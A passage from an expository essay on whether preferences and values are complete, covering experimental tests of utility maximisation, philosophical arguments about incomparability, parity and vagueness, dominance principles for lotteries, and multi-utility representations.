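|---|---|---|
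| 4 apples and 8 pears | £20 (bought) | £16 |
| 7 apples and 6 pears | £19 | £20 (bought) |

On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's basket and had a pound left for another apple, so she seems to prefer Monday's basket. On Tuesday she could have bought Monday's basket and had £4 left, so she seems to prefer Tuesday's. No utility function fits both purchases. The index measures how far both budgets must shrink, by the same percentage, before the contradiction disappears. Once Monday's budget drops just below £19, which is 95% of £20, she can no longer afford Tuesday's basket that day, so her purchase no longer suggests that she prefers Monday's. Her index is therefore 0.95, compared with 1 for someone who never contradicts herself. This means she has wasted up to 5% of her money through inconsistency.

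Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, applied this index to data from an earlier experiment in which 154 people each made 50 choices. For each choice, participants spent a budget on tokens in three accounts, at prices that changed every round, knowing that only one account would pay out. One account had a 1/3 chance of paying. Participants were not told how the remaining 2/3 was split between the other two.

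Only 20 people (13%) made choices that some utility function fits perfectly across all 50 decisions, and expected utility fitted nobody perfectly. But the median participant scored 0.964, which means she wasted at most 3.6% of her budget, and three-quarters of the participants wasted less than 8%. Most people therefore come close to maximising some utility function. Fewer come close to maximising expected utility, as someone building a cardinal scale needs them to do. On the index for expected utility, 54% scored above 0.85 and only 29% above 0.9.

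Some of the low scores reflect caution about unknown odds. One participant scored 0.94 for maximising some utility function but only 0.66 for expected utility. This person kept nearly equal amounts in the two accounts with unknown odds, so it hardly mattered which one paid out. That policy is systematic, but it may have nothing to do with how the person values the prizes.

People with high scores can also rank options differently. One participant always bought nearly equal numbers of tokens in all three accounts, as an extremely cautious person would. Another put nearly everything into whichever account was cheapest, as someone who doesn't mind risk would. Both scored above 0.96 for expected utility, so each has an almost well-behaved utility function. But they would disagree about many gambles, so no single function describes both.

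Independence is the most famous weak point of expected utility theory. In the early 1950s the economist Maurice Allais proposed two choices. In the first, people can take 100 million francs for certain or a gamble with an 89% chance of 100 million, a 10% chance of 500 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, they can take an 11% chance of 100 million or a 10% chance of 500 million. Many people take the certain 100 million in the first choice and the 10% chance of 500 million in the second. This combination violates independence, because the second choice differs from the first only in replacing an 89% chance of 100 million, which both options included, with an 89% chance of nothing.

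Economists responded with theories that relax Independence but keep completeness and transitivity. These theories may relax the wrong condition. *Ever since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) reports a companion experiment with 168 people and known odds. For most participants, departures from Independence were small compared with departures from more basic conditions. Those conditions are having a complete and transitive ranking, and never choosing a lottery when another offers at least as high a chance of reaching every payoff level and a higher chance of reaching some.

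The format of the experiment may account for some of these basic failures. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, had 308 people in Britain and Germany choose from 15 short lists of lotteries, five times each, without feedback. Participants could also postpone a choice, at the risk of losing 50 pence or cents. Only 7% chose a plainly worse lottery the first time, and 3% the last time.

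Dohmen and Gerasimou allowed that someone who chose different lotteries from the same menu on different occasions might be indifferent between them. With this allowance, 26% of the participants were perfect ordinal maximisers, meaning that some ordinal utility function fitted all 75 of their decisions.

| Decisions that have to fit | Some utility function | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 50 budget choices (154 people) | 13% | 0% |
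| 75 menu choices, ties allowed (308 people) | 26% | 17% |
| 75 menu choices, no ties | 11% | 10% |
| First 15 menu choices, no ties | 34% | 24% |
| Last 15 menu choices, no ties | 57.5% | 40% |

These percentages depend heavily on the number of decisions and how ties are treated, so none of them can be taken as the true share of people who have a utility function. By the last round, 78.5% of the participants were within one decision of a perfect fit, which people choosing at random would almost never achieve. So a well-behaved function fits few people exactly, but it approximately fits most people's choices between small gambles.

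People's choices can also fit a utility function well even when they cannot rank some of the options. The budget experiments offered no "don't know" answer, so a participant who could not rank two allocations might have chosen consistently by adopting a rule, such as always splitting her money equally, and her score would then measure how well she followed that rule.

### Whether noise explains the failures

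A defender of complete preferences can say that people have stable rankings but report them with errors. The best test case is a pattern psychologists found in 1971. People often choose a bet with a high chance of a moderate prize over a bet with a low chance of a large one, but then put a higher price on the bet with the large prize. Many researchers concluded that people have no fixed preference between the bets and instead form one that depends on how they are asked.

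O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* that people may not make errors equally often when choosing between bets and when pricing them. Someone who slightly prefers the safer bet might choose it nine times in ten but price it higher only six times in ten. A group of such people would look more cautious when choosing than when pricing, even though their preferences stayed the same. The researchers calculated how large a difference noise could produce and found that 80–90% of several hundred experiments were compatible with stable preferences.

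But group percentages are a crude test. For some of the experiments, O'Donoghue and colleagues could link each person's choices to her own prices. With these linked data, and assuming that tastes and errors follow a bell curve, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 data sets. They found no general tendency for people to be more cautious in choosing than in pricing. They acknowledge that a rejection might mean that the assumption about errors is wrong, so noise could still explain the contradictions, though less easily than before.

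Noise is a poorer explanation for the people who said "don't know", because someone who has a clear preference but makes random mistakes in reporting it has no reason to decline to answer. These people don't seem to have been careless either. In the word-of-the-day experiment, they took slightly longer to answer "don't know" than to state a strict preference, and the Toronto students spent longer on the rounds in which their answers went outside the hedger's limits.

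But they may have been avoiding mental effort. In Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment, about 40% of all postponements came from just one of the 15 menus, which offered two lotteries with low expected prizes and awkward probabilities such as 62.5% and 17.5%. Someone who postpones that choice may have a ranking of the two lotteries but not want to make the effort to work it out.

### Beaches, lives and protected values

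People's stated preferences can depend heavily on how they are asked. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) describes a 1988 study about two programmes for cleaning a polluted beach. One would clean it completely for $750,000 a year, and the other partly for $250,000. When 104 people chose between the programmes, 48% picked the complete clean-up. Another 170 people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally good, and their answers implied that only 12% of them preferred the complete clean-up. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 36% of people would rank the programmes differently depending on the method.

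The psychologists had predicted this shift because they thought people give the more prominent value, here the pollution, more weight when they choose than when they match figures. Random error alone would give no reason to expect a shift in that direction. Preferences about human lives can also depend on how a question is asked. In a well-known experiment, two groups chose between programmes against an epidemic that would otherwise kill 600 people. Both groups were offered the same outcomes, but one read how many people each programme would save and the other read how many would die, and their preferences differed.

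Cailloux and Destercke conclude that people's preferences are incomplete. On their definition, a person prefers one option to another only if she stays drawn to it over time and when irrelevant features of the presentation change. Even if she instead has two complete rankings, one for choosing and one for matching, anyone building a universal measure would still have to decide which ranking to use.

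Some people refuse to trade certain things for money at all. When a survey asks what their household would pay to save a species or a forest, they may answer that such things should have no price. Psychologists call these protected values. A person who really ranked a species above any amount of money would break the Continuity axiom.

But a refusal does not prove that she has a lexicographic ranking. She might find the species and the money incomparable, which would violate completeness instead. Or she might have ordinary preferences but object to paying for damage that a polluter caused. Further questions could help tell these cases apart. A respondent who gives the species absolute priority would give up everything she owns for it, while one who finds the two incomparable would not know whether to do so. One who objects to paying could say how much the polluter ought to spend. Researchers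 who only count refusals therefore learn little about how many people have lexicographic values.

The experiments with money cannot settle the question either, because no participant had to put a price on something they thought should not have one. There is some reason to expect more gaps in people's preferences when comparisons are harder. When Nielsen and Rigotti gave 200 new participants a difficult set of gambles, 76% said "don't know" at least once, about twice the usual share. However, they made the gambles difficult by hiding some of the prizes and writing others as sums to work out, which is a different kind of difficulty from a conflict between a species and a livelihood.

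### From how people choose to how they should rank

An approximate fit may be enough for an economist to predict how people will buy insurance. Nielsen and Rigotti think forced choices capture people's tastes fairly well in simple decisions, because people rarely say they don't know. But a universal measure also has to cover larger outcomes. If a person can rank 97% of everyday gambles, the other 3% hardly matter, but the comparisons she can't make between larger outcomes might be the ones she wanted a measure for.

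Even if people's preferences were known to depart widely from the conditions, that would not show that a complete ranking is wrong as a standard. Cailloux and Destercke give the example of a recruiter who studies her own past decisions and discovers a bias against applicants from one social group. She wants a better ranking of applicants than the one she has been using, not a model that reproduces the bias, and she can use her past choices as evidence of what to correct.

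Allais offered his paradox as an argument about how a rational person may choose, not as an example of this kind of mistake. Most economists later came to treat it as a finding about how people do choose. The statistician Leonard Savage, who gave expected utility theory its best-known foundation for cases where the probabilities are unknown, made the choices that Allais predicted. On reflection, he decided that he had been wrong and changed his answer. Both men knew what people tend to choose, but they disagreed about whether those choices should be corrected.

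If the measure has to fit the values people hold on reflection, it matters which failures survive reflection. Dohmen and Gerasimou have some indirect evidence. Between the first round and the last, the share of people who violated transitivity fell from 25% to 12%, although nobody told them about their violations. The share who postponed at least one choice stayed at 15–16% in every round. Practice seems to remove contradictions more easily than it fills gaps in people's preferences. But participants were also deciding in about 8 seconds by the end, down from 21, so they may have settled into a routine without thinking any harder about what they wanted.

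## Deciding whether two options are incomparable or only hard to compare

Someone who says she can't rank two options may have no ranking of them, or she may have one that she can't work out. Even if she has none, one option might still be better, whatever she prefers. More information will help someone building a universal measure if a ranking exists that people have not found, but not if there is no ranking.

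### The small-improvement argument

Raz's choice between music and law is the standard example. Let A be a career as a clarinettist, B a career as a lawyer, and A+ the same clarinet career with ten dollars more in salary. The argument has three premises:

1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B by transitivity, which the third premise denies. So A and B are not equally good, and since neither is better than the other, they are incomparable.

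Ten dollars is a good amount to use because it makes one of two otherwise identical careers better but seems far too little to settle a choice between a career in music and one in law.

The argument was originally about preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. The argument about preferences is hard to reject, because a person can simply lack a preference between A+ and B. But Raz's version is about value. To accept its third premise, we have to know that A+ is not better than B, not just fail to see that it is better.

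### Four readings of the same case

Raz accepts the argument and thinks that neither career is at least as good as the other, however well anyone understands them. He also gives a reason to expect such cases. Suppose someone offers a man a large sum to leave his wife for a month, and the man is indignant. Raz thinks he is indignant because refusing to compare companionship with money is part of being someone's companion. He rejects the explanation that companionship is worth more than money, since then anyone who gave up companionship for money would be acting against reason. The philosopher Ruth Chang objects that Raz's explanation makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

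Chang thinks the careers are comparable, but by a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". She argues for it by comparing the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, from Michelangelo down to one who is plainly less creative than Mozart. This last sculptor is comparable with Mozart because he is worse. Chang holds that a small difference in one respect cannot make two comparable things incomparable, so the next sculptor up is also comparable with Mozart, and so on up to Michelangelo. Since Michelangelo is neither better than Mozart, nor worse, nor equal, she concludes that the two must be on a par.

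The argument's weak point is its long series of small steps. The claim that one more hair never turns a bald man into a man who isn't bald also sounds right at every step, but applying it repeatedly leads to the false conclusion that everyone is bald.

Even if two options are on a par, the builder of a utility function can't represent that relation with real numbers, because any real number is greater than, less than or equal to any other. She can't give options on a par equal numbers, because A and A+ are both on a par with B, so all three would get the same number even though A+ is better than A. If "incomparable" just means that neither option is at least as good as the other, options on a par are incomparable.

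Broome thinks the real trouble is that "better" is vague. If we compare the music career with a range of law careers, from much better to much worse, we hesitate over those in the middle. If these middle careers are incomparable with music, it is false that law is better and false that music is better. If "better" is vague, neither claim is true or false, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald.

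Broome argues that the zone cannot be one of incomparability, because its edges would have to be sharp. Suppose the upper edge were vague. Then for some law careers near it, it would be false that music is better but not false that law is better. Broome holds that law is better in any such case, so the edge would not be vague. Since nobody believes the edges are sharp, he concludes that the whole zone is vague.

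Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, also attribute the hard cases to vagueness, but they reject Broome's principle. Suppose a sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is currently indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue. It is false that the original bronze is heavier than the statue, but not false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. By Broome's principle, the statue is heavier. By the same reasoning, the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue. The statue would then have to include only part of the crown, which is absurd.

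This counterexample does not affect a simpler argument for vagueness. Words like "better" are vague anyway, so if vagueness can explain the hard cases, we don't need a more mysterious explanation. Chang replies that hard cases feel different from ordinary borderline cases. We can call a borderline man bald or not as we please, but someone torn between music and law still thinks there is a real question to answer. Dorr and colleagues respond that whether a middling career counts as good is plainly vague, yet people who disagree about that seem to have just as real a disagreement.

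The philosopher Donald Regan thinks that we are merely ignorant of how the options compare. He holds that if we describe any two things in enough detail, either one is better or they are precisely equal in value. So either the first premise or the third is false, but we may not know which. Regan needs to explain what the unknown fact could be. If we don't know which of two planks is longer, we know how to find out, but even a complete description of a life in music and a life in law doesn't seem to settle which is better.

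| Reading | Is one career at least as good as the other? | What happens if one scale covers both |
|---|---|---|
| Incomparability (Raz) | No | The scale puts the careers in an order, or a tie, that does not exist |
| Parity (Chang) | No, but they are comparable | The scale has no way to show the fourth relation |
| Vagueness (Broome) | Yes, but it is not definite which | The scale is one of many that are equally acceptable |
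| Ignorance (Regan) | Yes | The scale may be exactly right, but nobody can check |

There is a single correct scale only on Regan's reading. If Regan is right, the builder could estimate the value of a career like any other unknown quantity. On the vagueness reading, completeness holds in a weaker sense. Each way of making "better" precise gives a complete ranking, but these rankings disagree about music and law. Broome stresses that the vague zone need not be narrow or unimportant.

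### Having to choose

A common argument for completeness starts from the fact that people do choose between careers. According to this argument, anyone who takes the law job over the music job must have judged it at least as good.

The small improvement is a problem for this argument. Suppose a student picks A over B on one occasion and B over A+ on another. If each choice showed that she judged the option she picked to be at least as good as the other, she would think A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as A+. By transitivity, she would think A, the clarinet career, at least as good as A+, the same career with more pay, which she denies. A defender of completeness has to say that she changed her mind or made a mistake. But she may have had no ranking and picked arbitrarily both times, which would not be a mistake.

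People also choose on grounds other than overall value. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson imagines someone who can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship. Anderson thinks this person would ask what she owes to her mother and her friend, not which is worth more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes an experiment by the psychologists Jane Beattie and Sema Barlas, who had people choose between ordinary goods, money, and things that people can't trade or that lose value when traded, such as friendship. The participants tended to choose things like friendship, and they found choices between those things and money the easiest. Beattie and Barlas concluded that people were following a rule rather than working out a trade-off. If so, even an easy choice need not come from comparing the options on a common scale.

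A more careful version of the argument starts from Chang's view that only a fact about how the options compare can justify a choice. On that view, if careers in music and law were incomparable, nobody could be justified in choosing either one, so anyone who thinks people can justifiably choose between them must conclude that they are comparable. But "no other option is better" is also a fact about how the options compare, and it is true of both careers if they are incomparable. The philosopher Nien-hê Hsieh argues that people who share Chang's starting point have no reason to reject this as a justification. Sen accepts this standard, although a series of choices that each meet it can leave a person worse off than when she began.

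A person needs some way of acting even when her ranking does not order the options, so having to choose does not show that everything is comparable.

### The logic of "better than"

Dorr and colleagues make a more ambitious argument for completeness. In their example, if John is "glofer" than Mary and Mary is glofer than Fred, we know that John is glofer than Fred, even though "glof" is a made-up word. Transitivity therefore seems to belong to the logic of comparative words, and they argue that completeness does too. Their principle is that if two things can each be as good as something, then one of them is at least as good as the other. The "if" clause excludes nonsensical comparisons, such as whether the square root of two is as tall as the Eiffel Tower.

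The inference "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's paper is better" sounds valid. But if the two papers were incomparable, its premise would be true and its conclusion false. Dorr and colleagues conclude that the best explanation of why we accept such inferences is that things are never incomparable.

A defender of incomparability could say that we accept the inference because we assume the papers are comparable. But then someone who hears "Taylor's paper might be as good as Kyle's" should be inclined to ask "Why do you assume that they're comparable?", and nobody would ask that. She could also say that people overgeneralise from ordinary cases, where things usually are comparable. Dorr and colleagues reply that people don't normally treat a pattern of inference as valid just because it usually holds. Most food isn't pecan pie, but no one thinks "this is food, so it isn't a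 pecan pie" is a valid argument.

Their other main argument uses a principle they call Strong Monotonicity, which says that if one thing is good and another is not, the first is better. Suppose two clarinet careers differ only in salary, $60,000 against $59,990, and the higher salary is just enough to make the career good. If Raz is right about small improvements, some law career is incomparable with both. But if that law career is good, it is better than the $59,990 clarinet career, which isn't good. If it isn't good, the $60,000 clarinet career is better. Either way, the law career is comparable with one of them.

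The defender could say that no good career is incomparable with one that isn't good, but it would be strange if ten dollars made a difference to the comparison with law at $60,000 and at no other salary. The defender would also need similar gaps between very good careers and merely good ones, between the best careers and all others, and so on, until there was hardly any room left for incomparability.

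She would do better to deny Strong Monotonicity, which fails on one natural understanding of "good". Suppose a career is good if it is better than some standard career, and we judge careers by Pareto dominance on two scores. Let the standard be (2,2). A career that scores (3,2) is better than the standard, so it is good. One that scores (1,5) is incomparable with the standard, so it is not good. But (3,2) is not better than (1,5), because it is lower on the second score. Anyone who denies Strong Monotonicity in this way has to accept that a good career is sometimes not better than one that isn't good. Dorr and colleagues think this is obviously false, and that we should give ordinary speakers the benefit of the doubt about it, as we do about transitivity.

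Carlson and Risberg (2025), in *In defense of value incomparability*, maintain that values can be incomparable and reply to the arguments that start from Strong Monotonicity. Because their reply is to those arguments, a defender of incomparability still needs to answer the inference about Taylor's and Kyle's papers.

Dorr and colleagues also argue that the small-improvement argument seems to work only because "better" changes its meaning partway through. Suppose the chair of a hiring committee says that two candidates have equally good CVs. An objector could ask whether one of the CVs would have been better if that candidate had taught one more class, and if so, how the two can be exactly equal now. The objection seems pedantic, because the chair was speaking roughly. In the same rough sense, A and B are equally good, but so are A and A+. In an exact sense, A+ is better than A, but then it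 is no longer clear that neither A nor B is better than the other.

Even if all this is right, it helps the builder less than she might hope. Dorr and colleagues treat the hard cases as borderline, so on their view one of the careers is at least as good as the other, but it is not definite which.

### Two boxes and a small bonus

Other arguments concern how someone with incomparable options should gamble. In his 2010 paper *Take the Sugar*, the philosopher Caspar Hare described a choice between two closed boxes, which we can fill with job contracts. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide which box gets the music contract and which gets the law contract, then adds ten dollars to the left box. You can take one box, without knowing how the coin landed.

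| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | Music and $10 | Law and $10 |
| Right box | Law | Music |

A simple argument for taking the left box is that each box gives you an even chance of either contract, and the left one also has ten dollars in it. The left box stochastically dominates the right one, meaning that for any given outcome, it gives you at least as high a chance of doing at least that well, and for some outcomes a higher chance.

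But if music and law are incomparable, there is also an argument that the left box is no better. If the coin landed heads, the left box holds music and ten dollars, which is not better than law. If it landed tails, the left box holds law and ten dollars, which is not better than music. Either way, you would not prefer the left box if you saw inside both. It seems odd to insist on it when you know this.

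If the careers were comparable, the two arguments could not conflict. If the left box were not better on heads or on tails, a complete ranking would make law at least as good as music plus ten dollars, and music at least as good as law plus ten dollars. Then law would be better than music and music better than law, which is impossible. So the friend would prefer the left box in at least one of the two cases.

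Defenders of incomparability disagree about the boxes. Hare, Ralf Bader and Wlodek Rabinowicz reject the second argument's principle that one gamble is better than another only if it turns out better in some state of the world. Miriam Schoenfield, Ryan Doody, and Adam Bales with two co-authors accept that principle, so they must give up the rule that a stochastically dominant gamble is always better. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, consider this a serious drawback, because nearly every theory of choice under risk includes the rule, including those that allow people to be very cautious.

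Hare's case therefore does little damage to incomparability. Someone who takes the left box only has to stop comparing the gambles state by state.

### A gamble that is better for everyone

Tarsney and colleagues replace the state-by-state principle with a weaker one, Negative Dominance. Under this principle, one lottery is better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. The two outcomes can belong to different states. Hare's left box meets this condition because it might contain music and ten dollars, which is better than the music alone that the right box might contain.

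Their own case involves two people, whom we can call Patricia and Quentin. Each could live as an artist or a banker, and these two lives are incomparable. A coin toss decides which lives they get.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed lottery | Patricia is an artist, Quentin a banker | Patricia is a banker, Quentin an artist |
| Matching lottery | Both are artists, each with an extra $1,000 | Both are bankers |

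The mixed lottery always produces one artist and one banker. If we change one person's career so that both are artists or both are bankers, the outcome is neither better nor worse, because the two lives are incomparable and nothing else has changed. The extra $1,000 is too small to alter this. So no outcome of the matching lottery is better than any outcome of the mixed lottery, and by Negative Dominance the matching lottery is not better.

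Yet the matching lottery is better for Patricia. Both lotteries give her an even chance of being an artist or a banker, but the matching lottery gives her $1,000 more if she is an artist. The same is true for Quentin. Tarsney and colleagues use a weak form of the Pareto principle for lotteries, which they call Personal Good. It applies only if each person is equally likely to exist under both lotteries. Under this principle, one lottery is better overall if everyone's prospects are at least as good under it, in the sense of stochastic dominance, and someone's are better. The matching lottery is therefore better overall. So if we keep both principles, the two lives cannot be incomparable.

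To show that one outcome is better than another, it isn't enough that it is better for someone and not worse for anyone. It has to be better for someone and at least as good for everyone. This rules out the argument that two artists with an extra $1,000 are better than one artist and one banker because one person is better off and nobody is worse off. The weaker condition leads to a cycle. Suppose *a* is the artist's life and *b* the banker's, plus and minus signs mark slightly better and slightly worse versions, and Patricia's life comes first in each pair. Then (*a*, *a*) would be better than (*a*−, *b*), which would be better than (*b*, *b*−), then (*b*−, *a*+), and then (*a*, *a*) again, because in each step one person is better off and the other's two lives are incomparable.

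Tarsney and colleagues prove similar results with whole groups in place of Patricia and Quentin, covering cases where the supposed incomparability is between a higher total of well-being and a more equal distribution. They also show that if outcomes have a complete ranking, Personal Good and some further assumptions extend that ranking to nearly all lotteries with finitely many outcomes. They replace each possible outcome of a lottery with an equally good one involving different people, then combine all these people into a single outcome without making anyone's prospect better or worse. Comparing two lotteries then only requires comparing two large populations.

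A defender of incomparability can reject Personal Good, as some egalitarians already do. These egalitarians may prefer a coin toss that gives two people equal well-being however it lands to one that gives each a slightly better prospect but always leaves one worse off than the other. Their reason doesn't help the defender here, because the matching lottery is the more equal of the two.

Tarsney and colleagues think it would be more natural to give up Negative Dominance, especially for those who see incomparability as vagueness. Suppose we fill in the ranking so that the artist's life is at least as good as the banker's. Then two artists with the extra money are better than one of each. If we fill it in the other way, two bankers are better than one of each. However we complete the ranking, some outcome of the matching lottery is better than some outcome of the mixed one, though it is indefinite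 which outcome that is. A weaker principle that requires only this would still explain why Negative Dominance seems right, and it does not conflict with Personal Good in this case.

There is also reason to doubt that Personal Good and Negative Dominance are both true without exception, even if nothing is incomparable. In one game, one person takes part in the first round, two more join in the second, four more in the third, and so on. After each round, the game stops with a probability of 1/3. When it stops, the newest players each get a life worth −1 and the earlier players each get a life worth +1. The newest players always outnumber the earlier ones by one, so the total is certain to be −1, but anyone who takes part has a 2/3 chance of a good life. A second game swaps the good and bad lives, so the total is certain to be +1, but each player has only a 1/3 chance of a good life. Personal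 Good favours the first game. If more total well-being is better, Negative Dominance implies that the first game can't be better. Whichever principle fails here becomes less convincing in the case of Patricia and Quentin, although that case has only two people and two outcomes.

### Apples, oranges and Independence

*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman, 2023) describes a similar conflict for a single person. She likes apples and oranges, and always prefers more of either. But she can't rank either of two trades against keeping what she has. One would give her four apples for two of her oranges, and the other would give her four oranges for two of her apples. Suppose she can let a coin toss decide which trade she makes. On average she gains one apple and one orange, which she would like, so it seems that she should prefer the coin toss to doing nothing. But she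 will end up with one of the two trades, and she prefers neither to doing nothing.

If she accepts Independence and values gambles over one fruit at a time by their averages, she cannot avoid the conflict just by refusing to do the same for gambles over both fruits, as Lederman shows. The notation (4, −2) means a gain of four apples and a loss of two oranges.

1. An even chance of gaining or losing four apples is as good as nothing to her, and so is an even chance of gaining or losing four oranges. By Independence, a lottery with equal chances of (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4) is also as good as nothing.
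2. Improve two of these outcomes, replacing (−4, 0) with (−4, 4) and (0, −4) with (4, −4). By Independence, the new lottery is better than nothing.
3. Now regroup the four outcomes. The pair (0, 4) and (−4, 4) involves the same number of oranges, so she can average the apples and treat it as (−2, 4). Likewise, the pair (4, 0) and (4, −4) is as good to her as (4, −2).
4. By Independence, the whole lottery is therefore as good as a coin toss between (−2, 4) and (4, −2). So the coin toss is better than nothing, even though neither of its outcomes is, which violates Negative Dominance.

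She need not be neutral about risk, since Lederman also proves versions of the result for people who are cautious or who care less about each additional apple. The proof does require her ranking to have gaps both for trades of oranges for apples and for trades of apples for oranges, but it would be strange if someone could always rank one kind of trade and not the other.

Most theories of incomplete preferences keep Independence, including those that represent a person by a set of utility functions. Lederman instead explores keeping Negative Dominance and restricting Independence, and he proves that a theory of this kind is consistent. In his theory, a person values a gamble by averaging the values of its outcomes only if all the outcomes are comparable with one another, and she still prefers stochastically dominant gambles. But she might think that each of two gambles is exactly as good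 as getting nothing, and that a coin toss between them is not. Allais's followers explain violations of Independence by people's concern for security, but Lederman sees no way to give that explanation here. He also has not found a simple formula for such preferences.

The defenders of incomparability therefore give up different things:

| Who | What they give up | What they keep |
|---|---|---|
| Hare, Rabinowicz | Comparing gambles state by state | Stochastic dominance |
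| Bader | Comparing gambles state by state, and Personal Good | Stochastic dominance |
| Schoenfield, Doody, Bales and co-authors | Stochastic dominance and, if they accept the other assumptions, Personal Good | Comparing gambles state by state, and so Negative Dominance |
| Johan Gustafsson, a philosopher who works on the value of populations | Negative Dominance, and Strong Monotonicity for "good" | Personal Good |
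| Lederman's alternative theory | Independence in full generality | Negative Dominance and stochastic dominance |

Someone building a measure of value can't easily give up Independence, because she needs it to construct a cardinal scale from gambles. Negative Dominance is easier to give up, particularly if she thinks that incomparability is really vagueness and can use the weaker principle instead.

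Someone who thinks all outcomes are comparable can keep all of these principles. With a complete ranking, Negative Dominance amounts to the rule that a lottery is at least as good as another if its worst outcome is at least as good as the other's best. But she has to accept that if we keep raising the clarinettist's salary, at some point a single cent makes the music career better than the legal one. Dorr and colleagues accept this kind of consequence, and say it is no harder to believe than the claim that a single cent can make a career good.

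## Using several scores instead of one

Someone who thinks music and law are incomparable can still use numbers by giving each outcome several scores. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that without completeness their theory would lead to a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they thought this was more complicated and less satisfactory, and did not develop it. Gorno and Rivello (2020), in *A Maximum Theorem for Incomplete Preferences*, quote the passage and suggest that economists have kept completeness mainly because it makes the mathematics easier.

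### One function that respects the ranking

Suppose a student could become a musician, a lawyer or a clerk. She sees two reasonable ways to score these lives, *u* and *v*, and can't decide which to use.

| | Music | Law | Clerical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u* | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| *v* | 4 | 10 | 0 |

She ranks one lottery at least as high as another only if its expected score is at least as high on both functions. Here are three lotteries:

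| Lottery | Expected *u* | Expected *v* | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: 80% music, 20% clerical work | 8 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| Q: 50% music, 50% law | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| R: 60% law, 40% clerical work | 2.4 | 6 | 4.2 |

Q is better than R because it scores higher on both functions. P is incomparable with Q and with R because it scores higher than both on *u* and lower than both on *v*.

In 1962, Aumann looked for a single function that would respect a ranking like this one, giving a better lottery a higher expected score and equally good lotteries the same expected score. The average of *u* and *v* does this for the student. It ranks Q above R, as she does, but it also ranks Q above P and P above R, although she has no view on either pair. Someone who saw only the last column could not tell which of its three comparisons were hers. Weighting *u* at 90% and *v* at 10% respects her ranking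 just as well, but it puts P first, with 7.52 against 7 for Q.

Such a function is still useful for making decisions. Any lottery that maximises it must be maximal, since a better one would have a higher score. So an adviser who had only the last column could choose for the student without passing over anything she thinks better. But Evren (2012) points out in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* that the adviser would not know which other lotteries the student might reasonably have chosen, or where she was undecided.

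### Recovering the ranking by unanimity

To recover the whole ranking, we have to keep both functions. A multi-utility representation is a set of functions such that one option is at least as good as another exactly when it scores at least as high on every function in the set. *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation* (Ok 2002) developed the idea for rankings that are "not too incomplete". Two years later, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that a transitive ranking of lotteries has a multi-utility representation by expected scores if and only if it satisfies Independence and a slightly strengthened form of Continuity. These conditions are roughly von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms without completeness.

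This kind of representation distinguishes incomparability from equality. Two lotteries are equally good if they have the same expected score on every function, and incomparable if one scores higher on some function and lower on another. It also fits the small-improvement cases. If a ten-dollar raise increases music's scores from (10, 4) to (10.01, 4.01), music with the raise is better than music without it, but still incomparable with law at (4, 10).

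*Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) describes an incomplete ranking as the comparisons on which a family of complete rankings, each given by a utility function, all agree. Someone who thinks, like Broome, that "better" is vague can treat each function as one way of making the word precise. The same functions are also available to someone who believes in real incomparability and doesn't think any of them might be the true measure.

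The set of functions is not unique. We could add the average of *u* and *v* without changing the student's ranking, because any lottery that scores at least as high on both also scores at least as high on their average. We could also multiply *v* by 100, because unanimity doesn't require comparing scores on *v* with scores on *u*. Each function is cardinal on its own, but the student has no single distance between P and R. P is 5.6 points ahead on *u* and 2.8 points behind on *v*.

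When outcomes don't involve lotteries, it is easy to find a set of functions that represents a ranking of them. Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, call the requirements "surprisingly weak" unless the set has to be finite. One construction, which works for every transitive ranking, assigns each outcome z a function that equals 1 for outcomes at least as good as z and 0 for all others.

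1. If x is at least as good as y, then by transitivity x is at least as good as everything y is at least as good as. So x scores at least as high as y on every function.
2. If x scores at least as high as y on every function, consider the function for y itself. It gives y a 1, so it must give x a 1 too, which means that x is at least as good as y.

This method works even for the lexicographic ranking of pairs of real numbers, which no single function can represent. But it needs one function for every outcome, and the ones and zeros only restate the ranking, without measuring differences in value.

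Sometimes a few functions can replace an infinite set of them. Cailloux and Destercke note that one lottery stochastically dominates another when its expected score is at least as high under every function that gives better prizes higher scores. With three prizes, we can check this by comparing two numbers, the chance of the best prize and the chance of one of the best two. In their example, three lotteries have the numbers (0.5, 0.8), (0.6, 0.9) and (0.7, 0.7). The second dominates the first, and the third is incomparable with both.

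When there are infinitely many outcomes, a ranking of lotteries can satisfy Independence and a standard continuity condition even though no set of expected-utility functions represents it. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) found this, to their surprise, in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*. It can happen only if the space of lotteries has uncountably many dimensions. If we can list all the outcomes and each lottery involves finitely many of them, the two conditions guarantee that such a set exists.

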